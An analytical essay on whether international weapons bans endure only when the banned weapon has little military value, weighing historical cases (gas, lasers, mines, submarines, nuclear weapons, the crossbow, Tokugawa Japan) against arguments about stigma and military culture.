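# Military utility and the durability of weapons prohibitions

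## What weapons prohibitions are and when they count as holding

A weapons prohibition is an agreed rule that forbids a kind of weapon outright. Governments have adopted such bans on poison gas, expanding bullets, blinding lasers, anti-personnel mines and several other weapons, mostly by treaty and mostly since the 1860s. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, trace the idea back to ancient Indian legal texts that forbade poisoned and barbed arrows. Their list of later attempts runs from a church council's failed ban on the crossbow in 1139 to the 2008 treaty against cluster munitions, which are bombs and shells that scatter many small explosives.

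Some weapons bans have lasted more than a century, while others collapsed in the first war that tested them. A common explanation, the utility thesis, is that bans last only where the banned weapon adds little to what an army can already do. The result of any test of this thesis depends on what counts as a ban and what counts as lasting.

### Three types of rule

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, starts from the premise that the parties to a conflict do not have an unlimited choice of weapons. An overview by the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes this law and advises governments on it, separates weapons that states have banned completely from weapons that they may use only in some situations (ICRC, 2017).

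The United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) prohibits states that join it from using laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness against any target, and from transferring them to anyone. It covers only weapons meant to blind the naked eye, or an eye behind ordinary glasses, so a laser that measures distance and happens to injure someone is not covered.

A use restriction allows a weapon but forbids some ways of using it. Under a 1980 treaty, for example, an air force may not drop incendiary bombs on a military target that lies among a concentration of civilians, but it may drop them on an isolated ammunition depot. A quantitative limit allows a weapon but caps its number, size or total tonnage. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the signatories kept their battleships but agreed on how many each could have, hoping to avoid an expensive building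 race.

Weapons prohibitions differ in which activities they forbid. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 forbids the use of gas in war but lets states make and store it. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also forbids development, production and stockpiling, and requires its members to destroy any chemical weapons they have. Both count as prohibitions because they forbid using the weapon against any target. But a state that has destroyed its stockpile must rebuild it before it can use the weapon, so it cannot abandon a ban on use as quickly as a state that has kept its stockpile.

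The distinction between a ban and a restriction is also less clear than treaty language suggests. Scharre and Lamberth point out that the treaties against mines and cluster munitions open with absolute wording but put complicated exceptions in their definitions. Most bans also apply only in war. Police regularly fire expanding bullets that armies have renounced, and they may use tear gas on rioters, although the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids its use as a method of warfare.

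### Unnecessary suffering and reciprocity

Many bans rest on a legal standard against unnecessary suffering, meaning injury beyond what it takes to put a soldier out of action. The standard goes back to the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which a group of states gave up explosive and incendiary projectiles weighing less than 400 grams. In the text, which the ICRC publishes, the states reasoned that the only legitimate aim in war is to weaken the enemy's forces, and that disabling as many men as possible is enough to do so. They concluded that weapons that "uselessly aggravate the sufferings of disabled men", or make their death inevitable, exceed this aim and so violate the laws of humanity.

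The ICRC's *Unnecessary suffering or superfluous injury* describes the modern rule as an attempt to balance humanity against military necessity. The rule mainly protects combatants, since other rules already forbid attacks on civilians. Scharre and Lamberth give the example of a bullet that leaves shards of glass in the body. The wound disables the soldier with or without the glass, which only makes surgery harder because X-rays do not show it.

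The unnecessary suffering standard complicates any argument about how a weapon's usefulness affects whether a ban lasts. Suffering is unnecessary only in relation to a military purpose, so almost by definition, the extra cruelty of a weapon that fails the test brings no extra military advantage. Where governments use this standard to choose what to ban, there will be some association between bans and low usefulness, regardless of why the bans last. Other rules have different origins. Concern for civilians drove the mine ban and the limits on bombing, and fear of an arms race led to the naval treaties.

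Reciprocity means keeping a rule because the opponent keeps it, and only for as long as the opponent does. Diplomats have often written this condition into treaties. The states that signed at St Petersburg gave up the projectiles only for wars among themselves. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Weapons* explains that the Geneva Protocol permits a state to answer gas with gas, and to use gas against a state that never joined. Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared before ratification that the protocol would no longer bind them if another nation failed to abide by it.

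### Military utility

Military utility is how much a weapon helps its user win or avoid losing, which varies with the user and the situation. *Military utility* (Andersson, Bang and colleagues, 2015) defines it for a particular military actor in a particular context, and combines the system's effectiveness, its fit with the rest of the force, and whether the force can afford it. A shell that performs very well on a test range may be of little use to an army that has no trucks to carry it, or that must send its own infantry across the ground it has just contaminated.

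A state that accepts a ban gives up the weapon's marginal utility, which is what the weapon adds beyond the best permitted substitute. Suppose that an army stops 40 of every 100 attacks on its trenches without artillery shells, 80 with ordinary shells, and 82 with a banned type. The banned shell would more than double the army's success compared with having no shells, but its marginal utility is only 2 attacks in 100 because the permitted shell is nearly as effective. Suppose the enemy then acquires armour that defeats ordinary shells, so that they stop only 50 attacks while the banned type still stops 82. The banned shell's marginal utility rises from 2 to 32, although the shell itself has not changed.

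Lasers are a real example. The 1995 protocol allows armies to use "dazzlers", lasers that blind a person temporarily without lasting damage. A gunner who cannot see during an engagement cannot aim, and whether his sight returns the next day matters little to the side he is shooting at. Scharre and Lamberth argue that the ban has succeeded partly because militaries can get a similar battlefield effect by permitted means.

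Governments base their decisions on a weapon's perceived value, which is what they believe it is worth, and they often have to decide before anyone has used it on a large scale. Its demonstrated value, which is the value it later proves to have in war, can be very different. Scharre and Lamberth note that the delegates who met at The Hague in 1899 to write rules for several new weapons correctly expected air attacks to cause trouble but did not foresee how futile defence against them would be.

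After a war, people readily conclude that a weapon nobody used had little military value, or that one everybody used was indispensable. Both judgements may simply restate the outcome, and no outcome could disprove an explanation that relies on them. Better evidence of a weapon's value comes from what armed forces wrote, bought and trained for before the prohibition came under strain.

### When a rule holds

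Durability is how long a rule keeps restraining the states it binds, and how much pressure it withstands. Scharre and Lamberth call arms control successful when it restrains the development of a weapon, the quantity produced, its deployment or its use. They treat success as a matter of degree. Few agreements have a perfect record, and some work for a time and then collapse when technology or politics changes.

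CSIS's *Do weapons prohibitions work?*, an older analysis from a Washington research institute, compares bans by how many weapons states have destroyed, whether they have stopped making them, and whether anyone still uses them. Destruction is the easiest to count, but it can make a treaty look more effective than it is. Members of the cluster munitions treaty had destroyed 98 percent of their submunitions, the small explosives inside the weapons, while 47 states with such weapons had not signed. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, whom Scharre and Lamberth quote, argues that one can hardly call a ban successful if most of the world has ratified it but the states that make or use the weapon have not.

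A rule holds when it restrains what states do, in war as well as in peace, and when some of those states are able to use the weapon. Compliance is weak evidence that a rule holds if the country could not build the weapon anyway, or if nobody has had a reason to cheat. For example, Scharre and Lamberth count the 1967 ban on weapons on the moon as a success, but they also judge the military value of putting weapons there to be low. Widespread use by the states a rule was supposed to restrain shows that it has failed, but isolated violations do not.

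Attempts to restrain a weapon can end in four ways:

- **Never adopted.** Governments discussed a ban on submarines in 1899 and again at the Washington conference of 1921–22, and neither proposal became binding law. Such failures belong in the record, because a count of signed treaties alone leaves out the weapons that states valued too highly to give up. A treaty can also exist and still belong in this group for the states that matter most. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons had 70 parties by July 2024, and no nuclear-armed state was among them.
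- **Adopted and broken.** States accept the rule and then abandon it in the first serious war. The 1899 declaration against gas projectiles did not prevent gas warfare in the First World War.
- **Held for a time.** The rule restrains capable states for years, until it expires, members leave or compliance collapses. The naval treaties between the world wars are the main example.
- **Still holding.** The rule continues to restrain states that could use the weapon, as the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers do.

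Some rules include an end date. Putney's *Declarations Of The Peace Conference At The Hague* reprints the 1899 declaration against dropping projectiles and explosives from balloons, which the powers accepted for only five years. Letting a rule expire doesn't violate it, but a short term suggests that governments wanted to be free to use the weapons later.

### The seven cases

Seven weapons, or classes of weapon, cover all three types of rule and all four outcomes.

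| Case | Main rules and dates | Type of rule | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding bullets | Hague Declaration, 1899 | Prohibition (use) | Still holding |
| Blinding lasers | Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, 1995 | Prohibition (use and transfer) | Still holding |
| Chemical weapons | Hague Declaration, 1899; Geneva Protocol, 1925; Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Prohibition (at first use only; since 1993 also production and stockpiling) | 1899 rule broken in the First World War; later bans still holding, with violations |
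| Submarines | Proposed bans, 1899 and 1921–22; London rules on attacks against merchant ships, 1930 and 1936 | Proposed prohibition; then use restriction | Bans never adopted; London rules broken in war |
| Aerial bombing | Declaration on balloons, 1899; rule against bombing undefended towns, 1907 | Temporary prohibition; use restriction | Balloon ban short-lived; rule on towns broken in war |
| Naval tonnage | Washington Treaty, 1922; London treaties, 1930 and 1936 | Quantitative limit | Held for a time; collapsed in the late 1930s |
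| Anti-personnel mines | Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | Prohibition (use, production, stockpiling and transfer) | In force but partly giving way |

Membership figures indicate how widely each ban applies, but little about its strength. The Dutch government's treaty register, Overheid.nl, lists no state that has renounced the *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the use of bullets*, which bans expanding bullets, though the United States never joined. Coupland and Loye (2003), in *The 1899 Hague Declaration concerning expanding bullets*, found that states had widely adhered to the declaration and that it had become customary law, which arises from states' consistent practice and can bind even those that did not sign. The American government disputes that the declaration is customary law. The laser protocol had 110 parties by July 2024, according to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, and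 the Chemical Weapons Convention had 193.

Chemical weapons are the hardest case to classify. Nearly every state has joined the 1993 convention, yet gas was used in the Syrian civil war. Before the convention, Iraq used gas against Iran even though the Geneva Protocol was in force. The ban counts as holding because most states able to make chemical weapons have not used them in war. This is a judgement about the general pattern, and it allows for serious exceptions.

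The mine ban is also changing. The treaty had 166 parties before the recent withdrawals, according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that it now has 162, after five European states left and others joined. Ukraine, one of the 162, has announced that it is suspending the treaty, although the treaty does not allow suspension.

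## The view that bans hold only on weapons of little use

The utility thesis is older than most modern weapons bans. Royse (1928), in *Aerial Bombardment and the International Regulation of Warfare*, argued that states restrict a weapon "in inverse proportion, more or less, to its effectiveness". He compared what international conferences since 1856 had banned with what they had left alone. The delegates at The Hague in 1899 and 1907 left high-explosive shells, shrapnel, mines and torpedoes legal, but condemned expanding bullets, which Royse considered inefficient, and bombing from free balloons, which he considered practically worthless.

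### Why states keep useful weapons

Royse's explanation starts from a difference between domestic law and the law of war. A government can limit what landowners or companies do because it has authority over them, but no one has authority over the sovereign states whose interests compete in war. A conference can agree on rules that suit every army, such as the Red Cross rules on care of the wounded, but it cannot make a state give up a weapon its defence depends on.

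One of his examples is privateering, or licensing private ships to attack enemy merchant vessels. Britain and France condemned it as barbarous at a conference in Paris in 1856. The United States had a small navy, saw privateers as a reserve force, and refused to give them up unless all private property at sea became immune from capture. President Franklin Pierce said that year that abolition would make the great naval powers better able to attack and other states less able to defend themselves. This is good evidence for the thesis because Pierce judged the military value of privateering at the time, rather than after a war had shown how useful it was. It also suggests that a ban can weaken one state far more than another.

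Royse's other main example is the explosive bullet. States renounced it in 1868, before any army had used it in war. It then proved effective in air combat during the First World War, and the jurists who drafted rules of air warfare at The Hague in 1923 permitted it. Royse concluded that a prohibition gives way once the weapon becomes useful. But by his own account no state ratified the 1923 rules, so they are weak evidence of what governments had decided. Later practice supports a narrower claim, that armies have ignored the rule where an explosion does something an ordinary bullet cannot, and have mostly kept it where the explosion would only make a wound worse. Scharre and Lamberth report that armies now regularly fire small exploding projectiles at equipment, despite the wording of the 1868 declaration, but have not commonly used bullets meant to explode inside the body.

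In his foreword, Royse went further and claimed that no power in modern history had voluntarily curbed an effective weapon to its own disadvantage. The only check on military usefulness he recognised was "social sanction", the minimum standards of a period, which had ended practices such as skinning prisoners alive. He doubted that any such standard yet protected cities from bombing, or that fear of reprisals was a reliable deterrent. In the Second World War, which began eleven years later, the great powers bombed cities much as he had expected. But they hardly used their large stocks of poison gas on the battlefield, which his argument explains less easily.

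### Effectiveness among other factors

Later writers have treated usefulness as one influence among several. In *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, Watts (2015) reviewed attempts to regulate weapons from poison to nuclear bombs. Watts, a law professor and US Army Reserve lawyer, identified six characteristics that affect whether states accept limits on a weapon.

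| Characteristic | Effect on regulation, according to Watts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | States rarely give up a truly effective weapon | Nuclear weapons |
| Novelty | Mixed | States accepted early limits on gas but resisted them on submarines |
| Deployment | States resist bans on weapons that their forces already use widely, but may accept rules on use | Cluster munitions |
| Medical compatibility | States more readily ban weapons whose wounds defeat normal treatment | Fragments that X-rays cannot detect |
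| Disruptiveness | Attempts to ban weapons that upset the military or social order nearly always fail | The crossbow |
| Notoriety | Public revulsion makes limits easier to achieve | Anti-personnel mines |

Watts suggests that effectiveness may matter most, because weapons exist to impose their user's will on an enemy. He divides effectiveness into access and dominance. Access is the ability to reach enemies who were previously out of reach. Burning liquid, for example, spreads through bunkers and trenches as few other weapons can. Watts thinks this is a large part of why states accepted limits on using incendiaries near civilians but kept them for use against soldiers, despite the suffering they cause. He makes the same argument about aircraft and submarines. Dominance is the ability to decide a battle or a war, and his main example is the American use of atomic bombs against Japan. Gas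 had given neither side a war-winning advantage in the First World War, and states soon agreed to a qualified ban on using it.

Rebecca Crootof studied bans in particular and found eight factors behind the successful ones, including the suffering a weapon causes, how clearly the ban defines it, and which states commit themselves. In *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015), an article about autonomous weapons, she combined her factors with Watts's into a list of twelve. The first two are that the weapon is ineffective and that other means exist to achieve a similar military objective. The second factor makes the thesis a claim about marginal utility. Crootof uses it to explain part of the laser ban's success, as Scharre and Lamberth do.

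Crootof does not rank the twelve factors, but in Scharre and Lamberth's reading, both she and Watts treat effectiveness as arguably the most important. Another reason to put it first is that some of the other factors partly depend on it. A weapon can upset the balance of power only if it works, and armies usually deploy a weapon widely because they have judged it worth buying. This overlap also makes the lists hard to test, because few cases separate usefulness from the factors that accompany it. Crootof and Watts also drew their factors from the same well-known historical cases that the factors are then used to explain.

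Watts himself concedes that political, cultural and religious influences may outweigh a weapon's characteristics, and that timing and personalities also matter. He cites anti-personnel mines, which were effective and widely deployed but which campaigners made easier to ban through years of lobbying.

### Military value against horribleness

In Scharre and Lamberth's framework, arms control depends on whether states want it (desirability) and whether they can make it work (feasibility). To judge desirability, a government weighs a weapon's military value against its "perceived horribleness", which includes the injuries it causes, its effects on civilians, and the danger that it will destabilise a crisis or a social order. The government must also weigh its wish to keep the weapon against its wish that its enemies did not have it. Scharre and Lamberth consider military value the most important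 of these factors because states put their own security first.

Scharre and Lamberth's main example is the contrast between nuclear and chemical weapons. Nearly every state has renounced chemical weapons, but the nuclear powers have kept their arsenals, even though nuclear weapons cause more suffering, kill more civilians and do more lasting damage to the environment. Scharre and Lamberth attribute this to the decisive advantage that nuclear weapons provide.

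The comparison is strong evidence that how horrifying a weapon is does not by itself determine whether states give it up. It is weaker evidence that usefulness does, because the two weapons differ in many other ways. Watts points out that people have long disputed whether nuclear weapons could win a war between two nuclear powers. Much of their value may lie in deterring other states from using theirs, and a government that thinks so has a reason to keep them as long as its rivals keep theirs.

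Scharre and Lamberth also reject the crude form of the thesis, in which states never give up a weapon that has any military value. Gas is useful even against well-protected troops because it slows them down and forces them to fight in masks, which make it harder to breathe, see and shoot accurately. If military value were all that mattered, they argue, far more states would use gas. They conclude that for most states the added suffering and the fear of retaliation outweigh the advantage. Watts disagrees, holding that gas never offered enough advantage to count as effective. Gas can therefore be an example of the thesis or an exception to it, depending on how useful one thinks it is.

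The thesis is more realistic if it also takes into account how horrible a weapon is, but it is then harder to refute. Without a separate way to measure horror, its supporters can explain any case in which states renounce a useful weapon by saying that the states must have found it horrible enough. Scharre and Lamberth do not offer such a measure. They say that how people come to see a weapon as inhumane depends on earlier bans and is not always logical, and that it is unclear why death by poison is worse than many other deaths in war.

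### The crossbow

The crossbow is the standard example of a ban that failed because the weapon was too useful. According to Watts, its bolts could reliably pierce the armour of the best-equipped knight by the eleventh century. A soldier also needed little training to use the weapon. On the usual account, Pope Urban II forbade its use against Christians in 1097 and Pope Innocent II repeated the ban at a church council in 1139. Scharre and Lamberth find that the crossbow was nonetheless widely used by the end of the twelfth century. Castle owners later required their tenants to own crossbows, and some cities made ownership a condition of citizenship.

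Historians disagree about why the Church objected to the crossbow. Some think killing from a distance seemed inhuman, but Scharre and Lamberth note that ordinary bows had a longer range and had provoked no such objection. They find it more plausible that the ruling class feared a weapon that let a commoner kill a lord. If so, the ruling class wanted the ban because it had the most to lose from the crossbow, but it adopted the weapon anyway.

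The 1139 ban on crossbows may be partly a legend. Watts quotes a translation of the canon that forbids the art of "slingers and archers" against Christians and does not mention crossbows, while Scharre and Lamberth quote one that has "crossbowmen and archers". Watts also cites a commentary that takes the canon to be about betting on archery at tournaments, not about war, but he says he lacks the background to judge between the two readings. The Medieval Sourcebook reprints the commentary in *Tenth Ecumenical Council*, where the editor describes the notes as often well informed but written from a pro-papal standpoint.

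If the commentary is right, the crossbow is not a case of a failed weapons ban. Even on the usual reading, the canon protected only Christians, so it restricted the crossbow's use rather than banning it. The Church also imposed it on rulers who had not negotiated it among themselves. Its failure fits the utility thesis, but a rule with so little agreement behind it might have failed for a less useful weapon too.

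### Firearms in Japan

Japan largely stopped using firearms in war for about 250 years, although its armies knew their value. Tens of thousands of Japanese soldiers carried guns in the invasion of Korea in 1592. After Tokugawa Ieyasu consolidated his rule in 1603, following a long period of civil war, his government ordered the country's gunsmiths to move to one city, put them on salary, and approved almost no orders for guns except its own. Scharre and Lamberth, drawing on Noel Perrin's book *Giving Up the Gun*, report that the government later bought only 250 to 300 small guns every second year. At that rate, gunsmiths produced at most 15,000 in a century, for about half a million samurai.

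Samurai culture prized the sword, and guns were a foreign invention, but Scharre and Lamberth think the decisive reason for Japan's turn away from guns was that it had almost nobody to fight. The sea and the weakness of its neighbours protected it from invasion, and the new government faced only one brief rebellion. They contrast this with England, where Henry VIII forbade anyone earning less than £100 a year to own a gun in 1523. When England went to war with France in 1543, he allowed every male aged 16 or over to have one. Japan's position changed in 1853, when an American naval squadron arrived to force the country to open to trade. The squadron's guns fired 64-pound shot, while Japan's coastal cannon were more than 200 years old and fired shot of six to eight pounds. Japan's government fell in 1867, and its successor rapidly modernised the armed forces.

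Guns were as effective in 1650 as in 1592, but without battles to fight they added little to Japan's security. A weapon's value therefore seems to depend heavily on the threats its owner faces. A state may give up a powerful weapon in a safe period, when it loses little by doing so, and want it back when an enemy appears.

The case is weaker evidence of how long bans last. Japan never outlawed firearms and had no agreement about them with any other state. A new government had good reason to keep guns from domestic rivals, whether or not it needed them itself. The disarmament was also less complete than is popularly believed. Villagers kept many guns to frighten or kill animals that damaged their crops, and Enomoto, who studies the history of Japanese gun control, treats its supposed early success as a widely held myth.

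### What would count against the thesis

A fair test of the thesis counts only a weapon's marginal utility in fighting, without subtracting anything for enemy retaliation or the shame of using it, and relies on estimates made before states came under pressure to break the ban. If retaliation and shame are counted as reducing a weapon's utility, almost any lasting ban will turn out to cover a weapon of low utility, and the thesis will amount to little more than the claim that states do what they think best.

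If the thesis is right, bans on weapons with low marginal utility should outlast bans on those with high marginal utility. A ban should weaken when the weapon becomes more valuable, either because a new threat appears or a substitute stops working. The states that expect to gain most from the weapon should refuse to join the ban or be the first to leave it.

The thesis makes low utility necessary for a lasting ban, but not sufficient. The collapse of a ban on a nearly useless weapon would therefore count against Royse's rule of inverse proportion, but not against the claim that bans last only on weapons of little use. A ban would refute that claim if it held through a serious war between states that could use the weapon and had judged beforehand that it would help them much more than anything the rules allowed. One well-documented case would show that "only" is too strong, and several would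 reduce the thesis to a tendency, which is roughly how Scharre and Lamberth already treat it.

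## The view that stigma and military culture matter more than usefulness

According to the utility thesis, a weapon's usefulness exists before any rule and determines whether the rule lasts. Critics argue that beliefs and institutions partly determine how useful a weapon is. An army that regards a weapon as shameful is unlikely to train with it, write doctrine for it or pay to improve it, and after twenty years of neglect the weapon may be of little use. Its low value would then be a result of the stigma, so it could not by itself explain why the ban had lasted.

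Critics disagree about where the beliefs come from. Among political scientists, Richard Price and Nina Tannenwald emphasise stigma in society at large, while Jeffrey Legro emphasises the professional culture of armed forces.

### How stigma can lower a weapon's value

Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence* (1996), reject the claim that states refrained from using gas and nuclear weapons because the weapons had little military value. They object that proponents of this claim often infer a weapon's low value from its non-use, even though military staffs had judged both weapons useful for particular tasks. American tests during the Second World War, for example, showed that gas would work against Japanese troops dug into caves.

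Historians usually give three reasons why the main European powers did not use gas against each other in the Second World War. Each side threatened to retaliate, governments and the public abhorred gas, and the armed forces were not ready to use it. Price and Tannenwald accept all three but argue that the abhorrence helps to explain the lack of readiness. Many new weapons meet resistance from conservative officers and burden the supply system, yet armies rarely give them up altogether. In their view, armies kept neglecting gas because it was also stigmatized. They describe the stigma as necessary to explain why states did not use gas, but not as the only cause.

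Stigma can also encourage the development of substitutes for a weapon. Price and Tannenwald argue that American leaders wanted precision bombs and other advanced conventional weapons partly so that they would not have to resort to nuclear ones. Each improvement reduced the marginal utility of nuclear weapons, but on this account stigma had helped prompt the investment. The argument is hard to test, because an air force would want accurate bombs even if nobody objected to nuclear weapons.

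Price traces the stigma against gas to a series of accidents. The delegates at The Hague in 1899 banned gas shells before anyone had developed one, largely because they thought the ban unimportant. After the First World War, chemical companies and gas-warfare departments in Britain and the United States exaggerated the danger of gas to win tariffs and protect their budgets, but their warnings strengthened the case for a ban. At the Washington conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts unanimously recommended treating gas like other weapons. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a treaty clause banning its use absolutely anyway. The treaty never took effect, but the clause became the basis of the Geneva Protocol.

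The 1899 declaration banned gas weapons before they existed, so the stigma against them cannot simply reflect poor performance. But the delegates were giving up nothing they already had, and their declaration did not stop gas warfare once the weapons were developed. The early history therefore shows that a ban can begin without a judgement of usefulness, but it is weaker evidence of why a ban survives.

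Price and Tannenwald find better evidence of a growing stigma in the way governments have defended gas. In the First World War, Germany argued openly that gas was no crueller than blowing soldiers apart with shells. When the US Senate debated the Geneva Protocol, Senator David Reed argued that it was kinder to blind an enemy for an hour than to riddle him with shrapnel. In the 1980s, Iraq instead denied using gas until the last year of its war with Iran, then said that it supported the general prohibition but had a right to defend its territory.

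Price (2013) made a similar argument about Syria, where both sides denied responsibility for a large gas attack. He thought the outcry and the denials had strengthened the taboo. Such denials suggest that governments expect condemnation, but Iraq expected it too and used gas anyway. If compliance and concealed violation both count as evidence for the taboo, it is unclear what would count against it.

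### Nuclear weapons in Korea and Vietnam

Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, defines the taboo as a shared belief that using nuclear weapons is wrong, not just the fact that nobody uses them. She examined American decisions in four wars against enemies that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons: Japan in 1945, Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf War of 1991. If only material considerations mattered, one would expect officials to have discussed targets, the supply of bombs and the risk of a wider war. One would also expect some to have treated public revulsion as a drawback, or rejected nuclear use as simply wrong, if a taboo mattered too.

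In 1950, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff gave several military reasons against using atomic bombs in Korea. The stockpile was small, they saw few good targets, and an indecisive strike might make the bomb less frightening elsewhere. But in March 1951, a research group from Johns Hopkins University told the American command that there were many large targets. It found that the real problem was preparation, since almost no troops had trained for nuclear combat.

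Tannenwald suggests that President Truman's aversion to the bomb after Hiroshima slowed planning for its use on the battlefield, and that the lack of planning then made Korea seem short of targets. This is her most direct example of stigma lowering a weapon's perceived value, though she presents it only as a possibility. There was also a practical obstacle, as a trial operation in the autumn of 1951 confirmed how difficult it was to find large groups of enemy troops in time to bomb them.

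Truman also refused to use a nuclear weapon where the conventional substitute had failed. Dean Rusk, then a senior State Department official, recalled that the air force had dropped the largest American conventional bomb on a dam on the Yalu River and barely marked it. The air force chief of staff told Truman that only nuclear weapons could destroy the dam, so Truman knew that a nuclear weapon would be much more useful against that target than a conventional one. But the river forms the border with China, so fear of a wider war could also explain his decision.

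President Eisenhower, who took office in 1953, wanted to get rid of the stigma. He agreed with his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that "the tabu which surrounds the use of atomic weapons would have to be destroyed". Dulles conceded that world opinion ruled out using the bomb for the time being. Their remarks are strong evidence that the stigma existed, because both men resented it and were speaking in private. They are weaker evidence that it would have stopped them from using the bomb, since in May 1953 their National Security Council approved a contingency plan to attack China with atomic weapons if the peace talks failed. China agreed to acceptable terms a few weeks later.

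The argument about neglect fits gas much better than nuclear weapons, which Price and Tannenwald acknowledge were central to American war plans from the late 1940s. The United States had plenty of nuclear warheads and suitable targets during the Vietnam War, according to Tannenwald, and the Joint Chiefs thought nuclear attacks far more likely than conventional ones to stop a Chinese intervention. Successive presidents still accepted a humiliating defeat without using nuclear weapons. If stigma prevented their use, it would have had to restrain leaders directly, because the military did not consider the weapons useless. Fear of drawing China into the war was again a competing explanation.

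### Legro's comparison of three rules in one war

Legro's *Which Norms Matter?* (1997) compares three sets of rules that governments took into the Second World War, on submarine attacks against merchant ships, the bombing of civilians, and the use of gas. The first two broke down, while the ban on gas largely held between the main powers. The same states faced all three in the same war, so many of the differences that complicate comparisons between periods do not arise.

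Legro tested two explanations. The first is that the strength of an international rule matters more, so states should be most likely to keep rules that are specific, long-standing and widely accepted. He ranked the submarine rules strongest by these criteria, the gas ban second and the bombing rules weakest. The second is that organisational culture matters more, so a navy, army or air force should press to use weapons that suit its established idea of how to win and accept limits on other weapons, however strong or weak the rule. He reconstructed these ideas from evidence such as internal correspondence, war plans and exercises, much of it from before the war.

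The strength of the rules was a poor guide to whether they would last. The bombing rules were the weakest and did fail, but the submarine rules were the strongest and broke early. The gas rules fell in between, so their strength gives no clear prediction. Organisational culture fits the broad outcome for all three weapons and also helps to explain differences between countries. German submariners had prepared to attack merchant shipping. The British navy planned around battleships, gave submarines a supporting role and was slower to abandon the rules. Britain's air force saw bombing the enemy's homeland as its main purpose, while Germany's was more concerned with supporting the army. Gas had no comparable place in any major army's preferred way of fighting.

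Legro therefore concludes that a service's culture shapes what its government wants, and that this mattered more than the strength of the rules. But culture often follows from circumstances. Britain was an island that depended on imports, and Germany had too few surface ships to blockade it, so submarine attacks on trade were more useful to Germany than to Britain. Each country's needs alone would predict much the same difference between the two navies. Culture adds to the explanation only where a service keeps using a method that suits its traditions better than its country's situation.

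Price and Tannenwald regard Legro's work on Britain and Germany as richly researched but incomplete. They argue that militaries often resist new weapons, so something else must explain why resistance to gas led to almost complete abstention, and they believe it was stigma. Legro's submarine case limits how far their argument extends to other rules, because it shows that a strong legal rule does not produce such restraint on its own.

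### A survey experiment on weapon types

Historical cases seldom separate a weapon's reputation from its effects. A survey can do so by describing strikes that are identical except for the weapon. In January 2023, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (*Too brutal for war*, 2026) asked 1,046 American adults about a hypothetical conflict in which China or Russia was fighting Japan and the United States was considering a strike on an enemy weapons factory. They randomly varied the target country, the type of weapon, the chance of success (65 or 95 percent) and the number of deaths ("some", "many" or "a massive amount"). Each participant judged ten pairs of strikes, rating each strike from 1 to 5 and choosing one from each pair.

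| Change to the strike | Average effect on approval (points on the 1–5 scale) |
|---|---|
| Cyber instead of conventional weapon | +0.06 (not statistically significant) |
| Cluster munition instead of conventional weapon | −0.24 |
| Chemical instead of conventional weapon | −0.73 |
| Biological instead of conventional weapon | −0.76 |
| Nuclear instead of conventional weapon | −0.91 |
| 95 instead of 65 percent chance of success | +0.18 |
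| "Many" instead of "some" deaths | −0.33 |
| "A massive amount" instead of "some" deaths | −0.57 |

Switching to a nuclear weapon lowered approval about five times as much as the higher chance of success raised it. Allison and colleagues describe casualties as the strongest influence, but chemical, biological and nuclear weapons each lowered approval more than any casualty level did. Such rankings depend on the options the researchers chose. Including a strike with a 10 percent chance of success, for example, would probably have made effectiveness look more important.

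People also gave stigmatised weapons less credit for being effective. The higher chance of success raised approval by 0.27 points for a conventional strike, but by only about 0.15 for a nuclear strike and 0.09 for a biological one. When participants had to choose between a nuclear strike with a 95 percent chance of success and a non-nuclear strike with a 65 percent chance, they chose the non-nuclear strike 76 percent of the time. The non-nuclear strike was seven times more likely to fail, as the researchers point out in *What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use?*, their summary of the results for the Irregular Warfare Initiative.

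Fear of retaliation does not easily explain these preferences. About 87 percent of participants expected a significant Chinese counterattack after a conventional strike, and nearly as many expected one after a chemical strike. However, the survey did not measure how severe they expected the counterattack to be, and people may expect a much worse response to a nuclear attack.

Earlier surveys found much weaker aversion. Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, concluded that American attitudes to nuclear use depended largely on military utility. In a 2017 study that Allison and colleagues cite, a majority supported killing two million Iranian civilians with nuclear weapons if it would save 20,000 American soldiers. Allison and colleagues suggest that they found more opposition partly because they offered more alternatives and described enemies that also had nuclear weapons.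 If so, the strength of a stigma depends partly on the alternatives available.

These surveys measure the political backlash a leader might expect, not what the leader would do in a losing war. Schwartz (2024) notes that scholars disagree about how much public opinion constrains decisions on nuclear use. Other experiments have found that opinion data can change the views of senior politicians and that public opposition makes officers warier of recommending force. But wars change public opinion. Tannenwald reports that after the Second World War, 80 percent of Americans surveyed supported the atomic bombing of Japan. Allison and colleagues accept that people might care more about effectiveness after an attack on American territory.

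### The reply from the utility side

Supporters of the utility thesis can reply that stigma results from uselessness. Watts quotes Alfred Mahan, an American naval officer at the 1899 conference, who observed that people had always called new weapons barbarous and eventually adopted them. On this view, moral objections last only against weapons that armies can do without.

The Korean evidence is compatible with this. Tannenwald found that officers who favoured nuclear use tended to think Korea had suitable targets, while those who opposed it tended to think there were none. Moral discomfort may have lowered their estimates of the weapon's value, or low estimates may have made it easier to object on moral grounds. Allison and colleagues also cite research by Horowitz and Narang, who found that states seeking weapons of mass destruction as a deterrent lose interest in chemical and biological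 weapons after acquiring nuclear ones. This can be explained without stigma, because these states have replaced a weapon with a better one.

The choice of cases is another weakness. Price and Tannenwald studied two weapons that had become taboo and acknowledge that they did not study weapons that had not, such as the machine gun. The armies of the First World War would all have benefited from giving up the machine gun together, but no taboo developed. Price and Tannenwald take this as proof that taboos do not arise just because they would be useful. A supporter of the utility thesis would answer that no army facing an infantry attack could do without one.

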